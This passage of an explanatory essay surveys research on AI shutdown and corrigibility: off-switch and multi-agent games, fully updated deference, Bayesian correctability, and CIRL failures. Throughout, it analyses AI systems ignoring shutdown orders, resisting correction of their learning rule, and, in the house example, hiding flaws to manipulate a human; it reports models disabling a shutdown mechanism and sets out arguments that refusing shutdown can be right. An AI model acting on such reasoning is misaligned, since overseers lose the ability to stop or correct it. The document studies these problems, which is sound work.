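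The researchers turned this into a test for missing features. The robot begins by obeying every order, for ten rounds in the simulation. For each of these orders, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should nearly always have obeyed. If the robot would have disobeyed too often, it treats its model as missing features and keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulation, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

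However, the test can only detect large gaps in which features the robot knows. A robot that knows one feature can make sense of only two of the ten possible orders in a round, those for the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature. A robot that knows nine of the ten features can make sense of all ten orders, so it would pass the test perfectly. This is because the ten actions are random points in nine dimensions, which form the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and every corner of a simplex is the farthest point in some direction.

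In this simulation, missing a few features would do little damage because all the features are equally important on average. A rough calculation suggests that a robot with well-learned weights would do better than a blindly obedient one as long as it knew more than about half the features. But if the one missing feature were whether anybody gets hurt, the robot would still pass the test, and the damage could be far worse.

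An initial period of blind obedience also does not change how a robot with a good model eventually behaves. Milli and colleagues point out that the robot could obey blindly for any finite number of rounds, or in randomly chosen rounds with a probability that falls to zero, and still converge to the maximum autonomy advantage. It would therefore converge to the same level of obedience.

### Two agents and one supervisor

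With more than one AI, each has to consider what the others will do as well as what the human wants. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can take action A, take action B, or ask the human to choose for it. In one version, the agents share the human's payoffs but don't know which of two games they are playing:

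| | Second agent takes A | Second agent takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent takes A | 3 in game 1, 3 in game 2 | 4 in game 1, 1 in game 2 |
| First agent takes B | 1 in game 1, 4 in game 2 | 2 in game 1, 2 in game 2 |

The human knows which game the agents are playing. When an agent asks, the human picks the best available outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The researchers call the two agents corrigible if the game has only one Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither agent would gain by changing alone) and both agents ask in it. They found that both agents ask when they are unsure which game they are playing and p is high enough.

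These maps show what the agents do with a given belief, but not how the belief changes. In an appendix on further work, Dable-Heath and colleagues predict that agents who update on a noisy supervisor's choices will converge on the right game and eventually lose their corrigibility. They base this on the edges of the maps, where the agents are certain of the game and no longer ask an imperfect human. They propose a way to simulate the learning but do not report running the simulation.

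For the two games in the table, the prediction can be checked by hand. If both agents ask, the outcome is worth 4 when the human chooses well and 1 when the human errs, or 1 + 3p on average in either game. If the first agent takes A and only the second asks, the average is 3 + p in game 1 and 1 + 2p in game 2. Comparing the two, the first agent prefers to take A once the odds in favor of game 1 exceed

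p / (2(1 − p)).

With a human who is right 90% of the time, that threshold is 4.5. Suppose the agents start with even odds, so both ask, and the human tells the first agent to take A and the second to take B. These instructions lead to the best outcome in game 1 and the worst in game 2, so they multiply the odds in favor of game 1 by p/(1 − p), which is 9. The odds now exceed 4.5, so the first agent stops asking after one round.

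The second agent asks again in the next round. Given that the first agent takes A, the second prefers to take B without asking once the odds exceed 2p/(1 − p), or 18. If the human again tells it to take B, the odds rise to 81 and neither agent asks anymore.

A more reliable human does not prevent this. The first threshold is always half of what one choice by the human adds to the odds, so one round is enough to cross it. If p is below two-thirds, the agents don't both ask even at the start. This calculation assumes that the agents consider only the current round, not what they might learn from later answers. The stakes are also low, with outcomes worth between 1 and 4. As in the worked example, a more harmful worst case would raise the thresholds and give the human a few more rounds of influence.

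Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest limiting how far the agents can stray from their initial configuration, but they have not tested this. The obvious drawback is that a limited agent can't learn much about its owner. In their example, it makes coffee that is good enough for everybody but never the best for its owner.

Having two agents also creates a problem unrelated to learning. In another version, the agents are unsure whether they are in a simple game or in one where each agent's best move depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs, an agent becomes less inclined to ask the human as the human becomes more reliable, so improving the supervisor could reduce supervision.

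### The value of staying on

A repeated game can also make an AI disobey before it is confident of anything. In the 100-round game described earlier, the AI ignores a shutdown order because its other action may still turn out to be valuable.

The size of this motive is easy to work out. Suppose the AI sees a probability q that some other action is worth g per round. There are m rounds left, and staying on for one more round to ask about that action costs k. If the human's next answer will settle the matter, ignoring the order is worthwhile when

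q × g × m > k.

With 99 rounds left and g and k both equal to 1, the AI ignores the order if it assigns even a 1.1% probability to the other action being good. If staying on carries no penalty, any nonzero probability is enough.

An AI becomes more confident about what the human wants as more rounds are played, while the value of staying on depends on how many rounds remain. In a long game, it might ignore shutdown orders early on because it has so much left to gain, and later because it is so sure of what the human wants. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, only learning can explain the loss of obedience, because their robot never risks losing future rounds.

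The extra reply "wait" fixes the 100-round game because "shut off" no longer has to mean both "don't do that" and "nothing you could do is worth doing". A rational human who sees a better option ahead says "wait", and says "shut off" only when there is none. Hearing "shut off" then reduces q to zero, so the AI has no reason to stay on.

But this repair works only if the human never confuses the two replies. Suppose the other action is equally likely to be good or bad, and the human gives the wrong reply 10% of the time. After "shut off", the other action still has a 10% chance of being good, and with 99 rounds left it could be worth up to 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 on average. An AI that loses little by staying on for another round will therefore wait for the human to repeat the order. A second "shut off" reduces the possible gain to about 1.2, and a third to about 0.13. If the AI loses 1 for each round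 it stays on, it will obey by the third order at the latest.

An AI that ignores a first order to shut down in this way does nothing and asks again, which is much less alarming than carrying on with what the human rejected. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the human wanted it off. If the problem is the proposed action, pausing is nearly as good as shutting down, but it is no substitute if the AI is leaking private data or overheating while it waits.

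Human error would matter less if the AI asked about one small step at a time instead of a long plan. But a person would then have to answer a question for every step, which takes time. A household robot that asked permission before rinsing each plate would be safe but not very useful.

Benavoli and colleagues show that when every question lowers the AI's payoff, an AI with no uncertainty about the human's utility never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. Without that loss, it would have been indifferent. In the worked example with a harm ratio of 100, leaving the human in control was worth about 0.21G to the AI after two quiet rounds. If each question lowered its payoff by more than that, the AI would stop asking one round earlier. Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values the role of supervisor not to penalize the AI for asking. That removes any penalty the designer has added,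 but not the loss from taking up the human's time.

An AI that no longer asks permission may still stop when told, as long as the human can interrupt it. The off-switch game can't represent this difference, because in that game acting without asking also means bypassing the switch. The difference matters to designers, since people may want a robot that rinses plates without asking but stops when told.

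### Signalling games and trained agents

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models a human who sends an AI a set of comparisons between options before the question of shutdown comes up. The AI uses them to estimate the human's utility, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer.

The paper includes a simulation of 1,000 cases, each with 30 noisy comparisons, in which the AI used one of four methods to estimate the utility. One method produced only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and the AI that used it never deferred. The other three also tracked the remaining uncertainty, and the AI's decisions differed little between them. A fully informed AI would also never defer to an imperfect human, because it would have no doubt about what the human wants, whereas the AI with a single estimate ignored the considerable doubt that remains after 30 noisy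 comparisons.

All of this happens in one round. In December 2025, eight months after that paper, Benavoli and the same two colleagues published a longer treatment that still did not include a repeated version. They left for later work a proof about whether a human who makes mistakes should report preferences honestly in a repeated game, which is a different question from whether the AI keeps deferring.

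Two of their results together still suggest the effect the commenter described. The first is that an AI generally can't find the best action in a single round and needs several to reduce its uncertainty about the human's utility. The second is that an AI needs that uncertainty to defer to an imperfect human. The rounds that make the AI better at its job therefore also reduce its reason to defer. This isn't a proof, because it doesn't establish how much uncertainty remains after a given number of rounds or whether that is enough for the AI to defer.

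Testing a trained agent would be more realistic than any of these calculations. The most obvious candidate is AssistanceZero (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which learned to help people build houses in Minecraft. It combines a neural network, trained to predict the human's next action and intended house, with a search over possible moves. Working with a simulated human, it built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert.

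The main experiments measure how helpful the assistant is, not whether it accepts shutdown. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and the human has no off switch. The assistant does respond to correction. For example, when it builds the walls too high and the player breaks one block, it works out the right height and removes the other extra blocks. To test whether growing confidence makes the assistant ignore corrections, a researcher could have the player break a block late in the game, when the assistant is nearly certain of the design, and see whether it puts the block back. But the assistant starts each house without knowing the goal, so any confidence it gains about the goal lasts for only one house.

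To make learning easier for a rival algorithm, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions instead of for the pair's progress. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may benefit from preventing the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself. An assistant with that incentive might resist interruption no matter how uncertain it was about the human's goal.

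*The Oversight Game* describes agents trained in a many-step game related to the off-switch game. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the AI learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without entering the lava. The main experiment used two language models with 30 billion parameters each, one as the AI and one as the human, on tasks such as managing a smart lock. The AI learned when to ask from rewards that included penalties for unsafe actions and for asking. It had no belief about the human's utility that could grow more certain, so its willingness to ask after training neither supports nor contradicts the commenter's suggestion.

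The best-known shutdown experiments with language models can't show whether a model becomes more likely to resist shutdown after watching a person leave the button alone for many rounds. Benavoli and colleagues describe one by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of tasks. The instructions had announced the shutdown in advance, and the models had not first gone through any such rounds.

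## Whether an AI that has learned human values should still defer

In the worked example, an AI that ignores a press after three quiet rounds is probably right to do so, because at that point a press is more than 99% likely to be a slip. Some researchers see nothing wrong with this, since an AI that knows what people want can serve them better if their mistakes don't interrupt it. Others reply that people need an off switch in case the AI has learned the wrong thing, and that an AI that has learned the wrong thing would be just as sure of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, made the best-known argument on this side, about what is now called fully updated deference. He argued that an AI that has learned all it can about its goal has no further reason to defer.

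### Three utility functions and five options

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* begins with the best case for deference. An AI assigns a probability of one third to each of three candidates for the true utility function, U1, U2 and U3, and no single outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI also believes that people's behavior reflects the true function. If that is U2, people left to themselves will pursue their own goal, V2, with results that are pretty good by U2's standard. The same holds for U1 and U3.

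The AI comes to favor U1 and starts acting on it, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U1 is wrong and that U2 and U3 are equally likely. Yudkowsky gives it five policies to choose from, labeled π1 to π5 (π no longer stands for the human's choice here). The values in the table are illustrative and assume that the best the AI could do is worth 1, that pursuing the wrong goal is worth 0, and that people reach 0.7 on their own.

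| Policy | If U2 is right | If U3 is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π1: keep optimizing U1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π2: switch to U2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| π3: switch to U3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| π4: optimize the average of U2 and U3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| π5: shut down and leave matters to people | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

By definition, π4 is at least as good on average as the policies above it, so the AI only has to compare it with shutting down. Let m be the outcome of π4, and let v2 and v3 be the outcomes people would reach if U2 or U3 were right. The AI prefers to shut down when

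0.5·U2(m) + 0.5·U3(m) < 0.5·U2(v2) + 0.5·U3(v3).

The people in the table are worse at getting results than the AI, but they pursue the right goal, so the AI still defers to them. Their advantage grows with the number of candidate utility functions. If there were ten equally likely ones and no way to serve two at once, the AI's best policy would be worth 0.1, and people would only have to do better than that. The inequality fails when a compromise loses little under each utility function. If U2 counts paperclips and U3 counts staples, a universe filled half with each probably scores higher than anything people would produce.

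Here, shutdown is worth whatever people go on to achieve without the AI, whereas in the off-switch game it was always worth zero.

### The sixth option

Yudkowsky then adds a policy, π6, in which the AI avoids being shut down, gathers as much evidence as it can about which utility function is right, and then optimizes that one. If the AI finds out for certain, π6 is worth 1 minus the value lost to learning, so it beats shutting down unless that loss exceeds 0.3. If the AI instead acts on a best guess that is right with probability r, π6 is worth r, so it still beats shutting down if the guess is right a little over 70% of the time. People's only advantage was knowing the right utility function, and that advantage disappears once the AI knows it too.

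This gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. It doesn't yet know whether it will settle on U2 or U3, but it can predict that it will settle on one of them and then do better than people would. Staying on has a similar value in the 100-round game. Yudkowsky goes further and expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to be as corrigible or incorrigible from the start as one whose final goal was always fixed. That seems right about the shutdown button, but an AI that still has to find out what it wants may ask many more questions and take fewer risks in the meantime.

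The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It doesn't know the color, so people try to persuade it that letting them shut it down is the surest way to get the color right. The AI asks them what their favorite color is, and once they answer red, it has no reason left to listen to them.

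In that story, the programmers made the AI's goal depend on human preferences in the wrong way, so they would want to correct the rule by which it learns. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would resist this as well, because the rule determines which goal it will end up with. The AI would see a change to the rule just as it would see an attempt to replace a fixed goal.

### Hiding the answer from the AI

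The AI would not keep deferring if a designer tried to block π6 by making it believe that no observation could ever show whether U2 or U3 is right. The AI was willing to shut down because it believed people would do one thing if U2 were right and another if U3 were. If that belief is true, the AI can find out which is right by watching people.

Suppose instead that people would do the same thing in either case. The AI would then learn nothing useful by watching them, and it would defer to them only if their plan were fairly good under both U2 and U3. But a more capable AI could probably find a plan that is better under both. In the table, if people could reach 0.7 under both functions with a single plan, the AI could follow the same plan, so π4 would be worth at least 0.7 and people would have no advantage.

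The designer could also make the true utility function independent of human behavior. But then the AI has no more reason to defer to people than to the lightning in the off-switch game. Once it decides it can't learn more, it optimizes the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, as if that average were a goal it had known from the start.

*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a forum post by michaelcohen (2023), points out that uncertainty makes an AI cautious only if the AI expects to learn something. The post proposes measuring this by how far the AI expects its later beliefs to diverge from its present ones, and notes that this quantity falls to zero over time. However long the game lasts, an AI can't expect to learn more than it was missing at the beginning. With three equally likely utility functions, that limit is log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. The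 AI in the worked example starts out missing one bit. The human's first response supplies about 0.71 of it on average, so all the later rounds together can supply only the other 0.29.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher in Russell's group at Berkeley, objected in a comment that the theorem behind the post doesn't show how quickly the learning runs out. michaelcohen replied that the total gain over all rounds is probably finite, which would mean that the gain per round falls faster than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. A finite total doesn't quite guarantee that, because the AI might learn almost nothing for a thousand rounds and then a good deal in one, for example when its owner first asks it for medical advice.

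### When refusing shutdown would be right

Defenders of utility uncertainty accept much of this and ask what is wrong with an AI that takes the sixth option. If the true human utility function is among the AI's candidates and the AI reasons well, then when it declines to shut down because it expects to do better by continuing, it is usually right about what people actually want. In the table, shutting it down would leave people 0.3 worse off. A disaster requires the AI to be wrong about human utility, and defenders blame that error on a prior that left out the true utility function.

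Rohin Shah gave a similar answer when reviewing *Human Compatible* for the Alignment Newsletter, writing that by the time the AI has nothing left to learn, it should know that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed. In comments on michaelcohen's post, Shah describes such an AI as "aligned but not corrigible" and adds that its knowledge needn't be perfect. For example, a household robot can be satisfactory without working out the best possible cleaning schedule.

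The worked example strongly supports this view. If continuing is bad, the human stays quiet in only 5% of rounds, and the AI disregards a press only if it has at some point seen three more quiet rounds than presses. The probability that this ever happens is (0.05/0.95)³, or 1 in 6,859. Even then the AI doesn't stay wrong for long. At a harm ratio of 100, it ignores the next press but obeys if the human presses again in the following round.

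Russell raised another objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the AI can announce it and wait for the human's response. If the human still presses the button, there is probably something wrong with the AI staying on, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell asks, what is the problem? His argument applies the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to observing.

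This is a good reply if the human has considered what the AI would do next. But a programmer who rushes to press the button on seeing blue paperclips may be rejecting the paperclips without having considered whether the AI should be allowed to stay on and observe. The AI could then reasonably take the press as evidence against the paperclips only. Rohin Shah discusses an AI that disables its button, does nothing for a while, and tries to work out why the human wanted it off. Shah thinks this is not great but hardly a catastrophe, and expects really bad outcomes only if the AI becomes confident in the wrong reward.

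Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop investigating once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, which may happen before it is certain. It can predict that this point will come, and it will protect itself until then. He was also describing a different AI from Russell's. Russell's AI has the human's utility as its goal, so a rational human pressing the shutdown button always counts in favor of shutting down. Yudkowsky's AI has a goal that its designers meant to match the human's utility but that differs from it. This AI may learn exactly what the humans want from a button press without gaining any reason to comply.

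### Whether a Bayesian stays correctable

The defenders' reply assumes that the AI keeps learning well, including from people who want to stop it. A commenter on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post about fixing AI designs by trial and error, argued that Bayesian updating always remains correctable. The commenter's example was that people would soon change their minds if the sun failed to rise in the east, however many sunrises they had seen. The commenter also pointed out that a Bayesian can't predict which way its own beliefs will move, and inferred that the next update always has a 50% chance of being a drop in confidence.

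The point about prediction is correct in one sense. The average of the probabilities an AI might hold after the next observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must equal the probability it holds now. If the average were higher, the AI should already have raised its estimate. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. In the worked example, the AI is 99.72% sure after two quiet rounds that continuing is good, and the next round can go two ways:

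| What the human does | How likely the AI thinks this is | Its probability afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays quiet | 94.8% | 99.99% | +0.26 |
| Presses | 5.2% | 95.00% | −4.72 |

A rise is about 18 times as likely as a drop, but the drop is about 18 times as large, so the average afterwards is again 99.72%. An AI that is already very sure of something should usually expect a large chance of becoming slightly surer and a small chance of becoming much less sure.

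The martingale property also doesn't prevent the AI from becoming certain. It describes what the AI can expect without knowing whether continuing is good or bad. Allowing for slips, the odds that continuing is good grow in the long run by a factor of about 14 per round if it is good, and shrink at the same rate if it is bad. The AI can't tell in advance which will happen, but it can be confident that it will end up nearly certain one way or the other.

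The commenter also claimed that however much evidence has accumulated, an equal amount of opposing evidence can always undo it. This is true of the AI in the worked example as long as the human sometimes makes mistakes. But undoing a hundred rounds without a press takes 99 presses, and most people would not call such a machine correctable.

Another suggestion in the same comment would help more. A reasoner that only approximates Bayesian updating should suspect that the truth is something it hasn't considered once it meets about 30 bits of contrary evidence, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion coincidence. In the worked example, an AI that is sure continuing is good expects a mistaken press in 5% of rounds, so each press adds only 4.3 bits, and seven in a row add up to about 30. The AI would then start looking for a new explanation, whether it had previously seen ten rounds without a press or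 a million.

Seven presses are much better than 99, but still a lot if the AI is doing harm in the meantime. The improvement comes from letting the AI invent new hypotheses. A strict Bayesian only redistributes probability among the hypotheses it started with, so a designer would have to add a rule for inventing new ones and hope that the AI invents the right one.

The commenter accepts that a good Bayesian will eventually treat people as no more than a source of data, and considers it unreasonable to ask a rational agent for anything else. Another participant replied that a mechanism that stops working after some number of updates isn't what researchers meant by corrigibility. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of that word, but it also has practical consequences. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the original idea as an AI that understands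 it may be flawed, and whose designers have made sure that this understanding doesn't fade as it learns. The post compares this to a person who keeps to a moral rule even when sure that breaking it would do more good. It is easy to write a toy prior that never updates on a particular belief, but much harder to build a general reasoner that becomes confident about nearly everything except whether it is flawed.

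According to Arbital, this belief would have to be an odd one. The AI would have to think that its reasoning about its goal will lead to the wrong answer, even after it takes this problem into account, and that shutting down is the one exception. Yudkowsky compares it to the decision theory puzzle Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. Yudkowsky thinks the puzzle may be worth studying for this purpose but doesn't claim that it leads to a working design.

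### An AI that would rather not know

An AI may also not reason the way the defenders assume. Neth examines cases where the conditions of Good's theorem about free information don't hold, so an AI might choose not to learn what the human wants.

Some decision theories depart from expected utility by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, and many people seem to choose in this way. In a simple version, an agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability instead of the probability itself. Suppose that the AI in the worked example uses this rule, that it has seen one quiet round, and that continuing when it is bad does only half as much harm as continuing does good otherwise. The AI is 95% sure that continuing is good, so continuing without listening is worth

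−0.5 + 1.5 × 0.95² ≈ 0.85,

in units of G. If it listens and the human presses, its confidence drops to 50%. Continuing would then be worth −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5² ≈ −0.13, so it would stop. But the AI knows in advance that half of all presses at this stage are slips. Seen from before the human's answer, the policy of listening and then doing what seems best is worth only about 0.81. The AI would therefore rather cut the wire than receive a message that it would obey. An AI that maximized expected utility would ignore the press in this case, but it would lose nothing by hearing it.

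Designers could avoid building an AI that cares about risk. Neth considers this reasonable but points out that people who care about risk may want an AI acting for them to care about it too. The same difficulty arises with an AI that uses ranges of probabilities because it lacks the evidence for exact ones.

An AI's doubts about its own updating can have the same effect. According to Neth, if there is any chance, however small, that it will update incorrectly, there is some situation where it should turn down free information. People sometimes do this sensibly, as when they avoid reading about symptoms because they know they will overreact. So approximate updating doesn't restore the guarantee, and a capable AI would realize anyway that it is a physical machine whose updating might break. The theorem also doesn't apply if an assistant's question changes what Alice wants, and the assistant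 may have a reason to steer her toward wishes that are easier to satisfy.

Even an AI that is always willing to listen may not obey, as the hotel example showed. The human's answers can be misleading, because people lie, deceive themselves or answer strategically, and an AI that ruled this out would understand people too poorly to be of much use. How much error the AI can tolerate depends on its prior. Let q be the chance that Alice dislikes the hotel, and keep the range of possible values 100 units wide. The assistant books without asking when Alice's error rate exceeds

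q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

| How sure the assistant is that Alice will like the hotel | Error rate above which it doesn't ask |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

Each row has its own prior, and the designer has to choose one. Neth argues that designers now have to write down the right prior over reward functions, which is presumably as hard as writing down the right reward function. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to let designers avoid having to specify that function.

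These results show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. Neth doesn't estimate this, but argues that defenders have given no good reason to expect failures to be rare and that a single failure could be irreversible. In an example borrowed from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI were confident enough in the plan and slightly doubtful about the answers it gets from people, it would go ahead without asking.

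### Whether the AI's model of the human is right

The defenders' other condition is that the AI gives the true utility function some probability from the start. Critics can accept that such an AI would turn out well and still be dissatisfied. They became interested in corrigibility because they doubt that anyone can write a learning procedure that reaches the right values even with unlimited data, and they wanted a safeguard in case nobody can. Uncertainty about utility doesn't provide one, because once the AI has seen all the evidence, the outcome depends on whether the procedure was right.

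Arbital agrees with the defenders about the case where designers have a prior that reliably leads to human values. The designers could then tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked, and it would be cautious while learning because caution would serve those values. But in 2017 Yudkowsky knew of no formal proposal for such a prior that had survived criticism.

More data may not help, because an AI that learns from behavior has to know how behavior relates to wants. Somebody who eats ice cream every night may love it or may be failing to keep to a diet, and an AI could watch for years without being able to tell which. It needs a model of human error, and if that model is wrong, it will misread the behavior it sees. Shah doesn't find fully updated deference a compelling objection in itself, but regards getting this model right as one of two real obstacles to utility uncertainty. The other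 is making sure that the AI's candidate utility functions include the true one.

In Rohin Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, Russell's answer to the second obstacle is that the AI should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with fairly simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones whenever the simple ones explain the data badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may need too much computation. The approach also wouldn't correct a wrong model of human error.

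In the Astral Codex Ten exchange, Russell also defended learning against the charge that it only replaces the problem of specifying human values with the problem of specifying how to learn them. He argued that a person who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a program that finds it and prove the program correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he argued that this doesn't help with shutdown, because an AI with a faulty learning rule will defend what it has learned as firmly as an AI with a faulty goal will defend that goal.

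Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about small errors. Russell argued that if the AI settles on a utility function 0.1% away from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve on their own. But this is true only if the 0.1% measures how much people lose when the AI optimizes the wrong function. Two functions can give the same values to 99.9% of outcomes and still rank very different outcomes highest, and a powerful optimizer will look for the highest-ranked outcome. Yudkowsky expects errors of this kind, and thinks that with any rule now known, the AI's final goal would be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about.

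Designers may not need a perfect rule yet. Russell reportedly accepts that learning values may be hard in the limit, but thinks cognitive science may keep pace with AI, so that the best available model of people is always good enough for the systems in use. Before deploying an AI, designers could also let it learn as much as possible and inspect what it has learned. This is plausible as a stopgap, and some of the critics agree. It becomes riskier if companies select systems more for capability than for accurate beliefs, because the systems' capabilities may then improve faster than their models of people.

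Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side, but suggests that Russell and Yudkowsky really disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that no evidence will correct. If it can't, Russell's argument holds, and an AI that ignores a press of the button is usually acting in people's interest. If it can, Yudkowsky is right that the AI's earlier uncertainty won't help anyone to stop it. In the worked example, when continuing is bad and the AI has the right model of the human, it comes to disregard the button in one case out of 6,859. If the human isn't watching and the AI has never considered that possibility, it always comes to disregard the button after three rounds.

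## Wrong models of the human and unequal information

An AI that assumes an absent human is content has a wrong model of the human. The comment about repeated games responded to a 2016 post that describes three other failures of this kind. These failures came up in discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, after Hadfield-Menell gave a talk on the off-switch problem.

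All three arise because an AI in CIRL interprets each human action as the human's half of the best joint strategy, even if it has good evidence that people don't behave like that. According to the post, random slips and slight biases do little damage, because the AI still moves toward the right reward function. Other kinds of irrationality, and plain ignorance, can move it toward the wrong one.

### A house with hidden flaws

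In the most alarming example, an AI builds a house and a human either approves it or has it torn down. If the AI builds openly, 80% of its houses are flawless. It can also hide any flaws, and this always works. The AI doesn't know whether the human minds being manipulated this way.

| | Human approves | Human has it torn down |
|---|---|---|
| Open building | 10 | 0 |
| Hidden flaws, human minds | −100 | 0 |
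| Hidden flaws, human likes being manipulated | 11 | 0 |

Suppose the AI considers the two attitudes equally likely. A house built openly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, since the human rejects the flawed ones. If the AI hides the flaws, it expects a human who minds manipulation to reject the house and a human who likes it to approve, so the average value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. If the AI has only one house to build, it therefore builds openly.

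Repetition makes manipulation more attractive to the AI. It believes that building one house with hidden flaws would reveal whether the human minds. After that, it could earn 8 per house from a human who minds and 11 from one who doesn't, or 9.5 on average. Over n houses, trying the manipulation first is worth 5.5 + 9.5(n − 1), compared with 8n for building openly throughout. The AI therefore tries the manipulation if it expects to build at least three houses.

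A real human can't see the hidden flaws, so they approve the house. The AI assumed that anyone who minded manipulation would have refused, so it concludes that this human values manipulation highly, and it hides the flaws in every later house. If the human does mind, each of those houses is worth −100, but the AI records its value as 11.

An AI that knew people approve any house that looks sound would learn nothing from their approval. It would stay at even odds, so the expected value of a house with hidden flaws would be 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 100 = −44.5, and the AI would build openly instead.

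Stuart Armstrong's *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* (2018) describes the problem more generally. Suppose the AI can take some action, such as tricking or drugging the human, after which the human pursues a different goal. The AI could dismiss the new behavior as irrational, but only if it already knew which of its own actions were manipulative, and then the problem would not arise. It could also treat the human as fully rational, with a considered wish for one thing after the manipulation and another without it. The AI would then formally only be learning the human's goal, but in practice its first move would choose that goal, and it would tend to choose whichever was easier to satisfy. In the shutdown case, the AI might talk the human out of pressing the button and then treat the lack of a press as evidence that the human wants the AI to keep running.

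One commenter wondered whether this was a serious failing, since it is hard to see how any AI could serve people who can't work out what they want. That defense is reasonable when people are confused, but the human in the house example knows exactly what they want and lacks only a fact about the house.

### Circular choices and an unsolved puzzle

People's choices are sometimes circular. In the post's example, a human picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3 when offered all three. The AI assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. A, B and C are worth 0, 10 and 5 under the first, and 0, 5 and 10 under the second. Offering all three options at once lowers the payoff by 1.

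The AI offers only B and C, because it expects the human to take the better of the two and A is worthless under both hypotheses. The human picks B, so the AI becomes confident in the first hypothesis. The answers look consistent because the AI never offers the full set, from which the human would pick C more often than B, or just A and B, from which the human would pick A and contradict both hypotheses.

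Even a simple agent can make circular choices. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes an agent with three rankings of the possible outcomes. It takes an action if at least two rankings favor it and otherwise picks at random. If the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. A human brain is far less orderly than this, and orthonormal doubts that anything like CIRL could infer what a human values.

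The remaining example involves a human who wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The AI could solve it without one, and CIRL makes it assume that the human could too. When the human gives up, the AI therefore infers that they never wanted to solve it. If giving a hint has any downside, however small, the AI will never give one.

### Silence from a human who has not noticed

As with approving the house or giving up on the puzzle, a human may leave the shutdown button alone because they don't understand what the AI is doing, even though they would press it if they did. An AI that assumes they fully understand will conclude that they are content.

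In the worked example, the AI expects the human to press the button in 95% of rounds when continuing is bad, and it updates on that basis even if the true figure is lower. It disregards a press once rounds without a press outnumber presses by three at a harm ratio of 100, or by six at a ratio of a million. If the human actually presses with probability r when continuing is bad, the chance that the AI ever reaches this point is ((1 − r)/r)³ or ((1 − r)/r)⁶, respectively, when r is above one half, and 1 otherwise.

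| How often the human really presses when continuing is bad | Chance that the AI ever disregards the button, harm ratio 100 | Same, harm ratio 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 6,859 | 1 in 47 million |
| 80% | 1 in 64 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 60% | 30% | 9% |
| 50% or less | 100% | 100% |

A human who catches four in five problems is still fairly safe, but one who catches fewer than half has no protection, however high the stakes. This is because rounds without a button press outnumber rounds with one in the long run, so the AI's odds grow without limit. More data makes the AI more confident and the problem worse.

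The AI would do better if it knew how often this human notices problems. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a human who gives feedback without noticing a vulnerability in some code. Several reward functions may then fit the feedback equally well, but an AI with an accurate model of what the human believed they were looking at can sometimes work out the right one.

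Such models are hard to obtain, and Laidlaw and colleagues consider it unclear how to get a good one. When they tested models of human players for their Minecraft assistant, those that assumed people act to maximize a reward predicted real players poorly and built houses faster than the players did. An assistant that relied on one of these models would overestimate how capable its human was, much like the AI in the puzzle example.

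### What behavior alone cannot reveal

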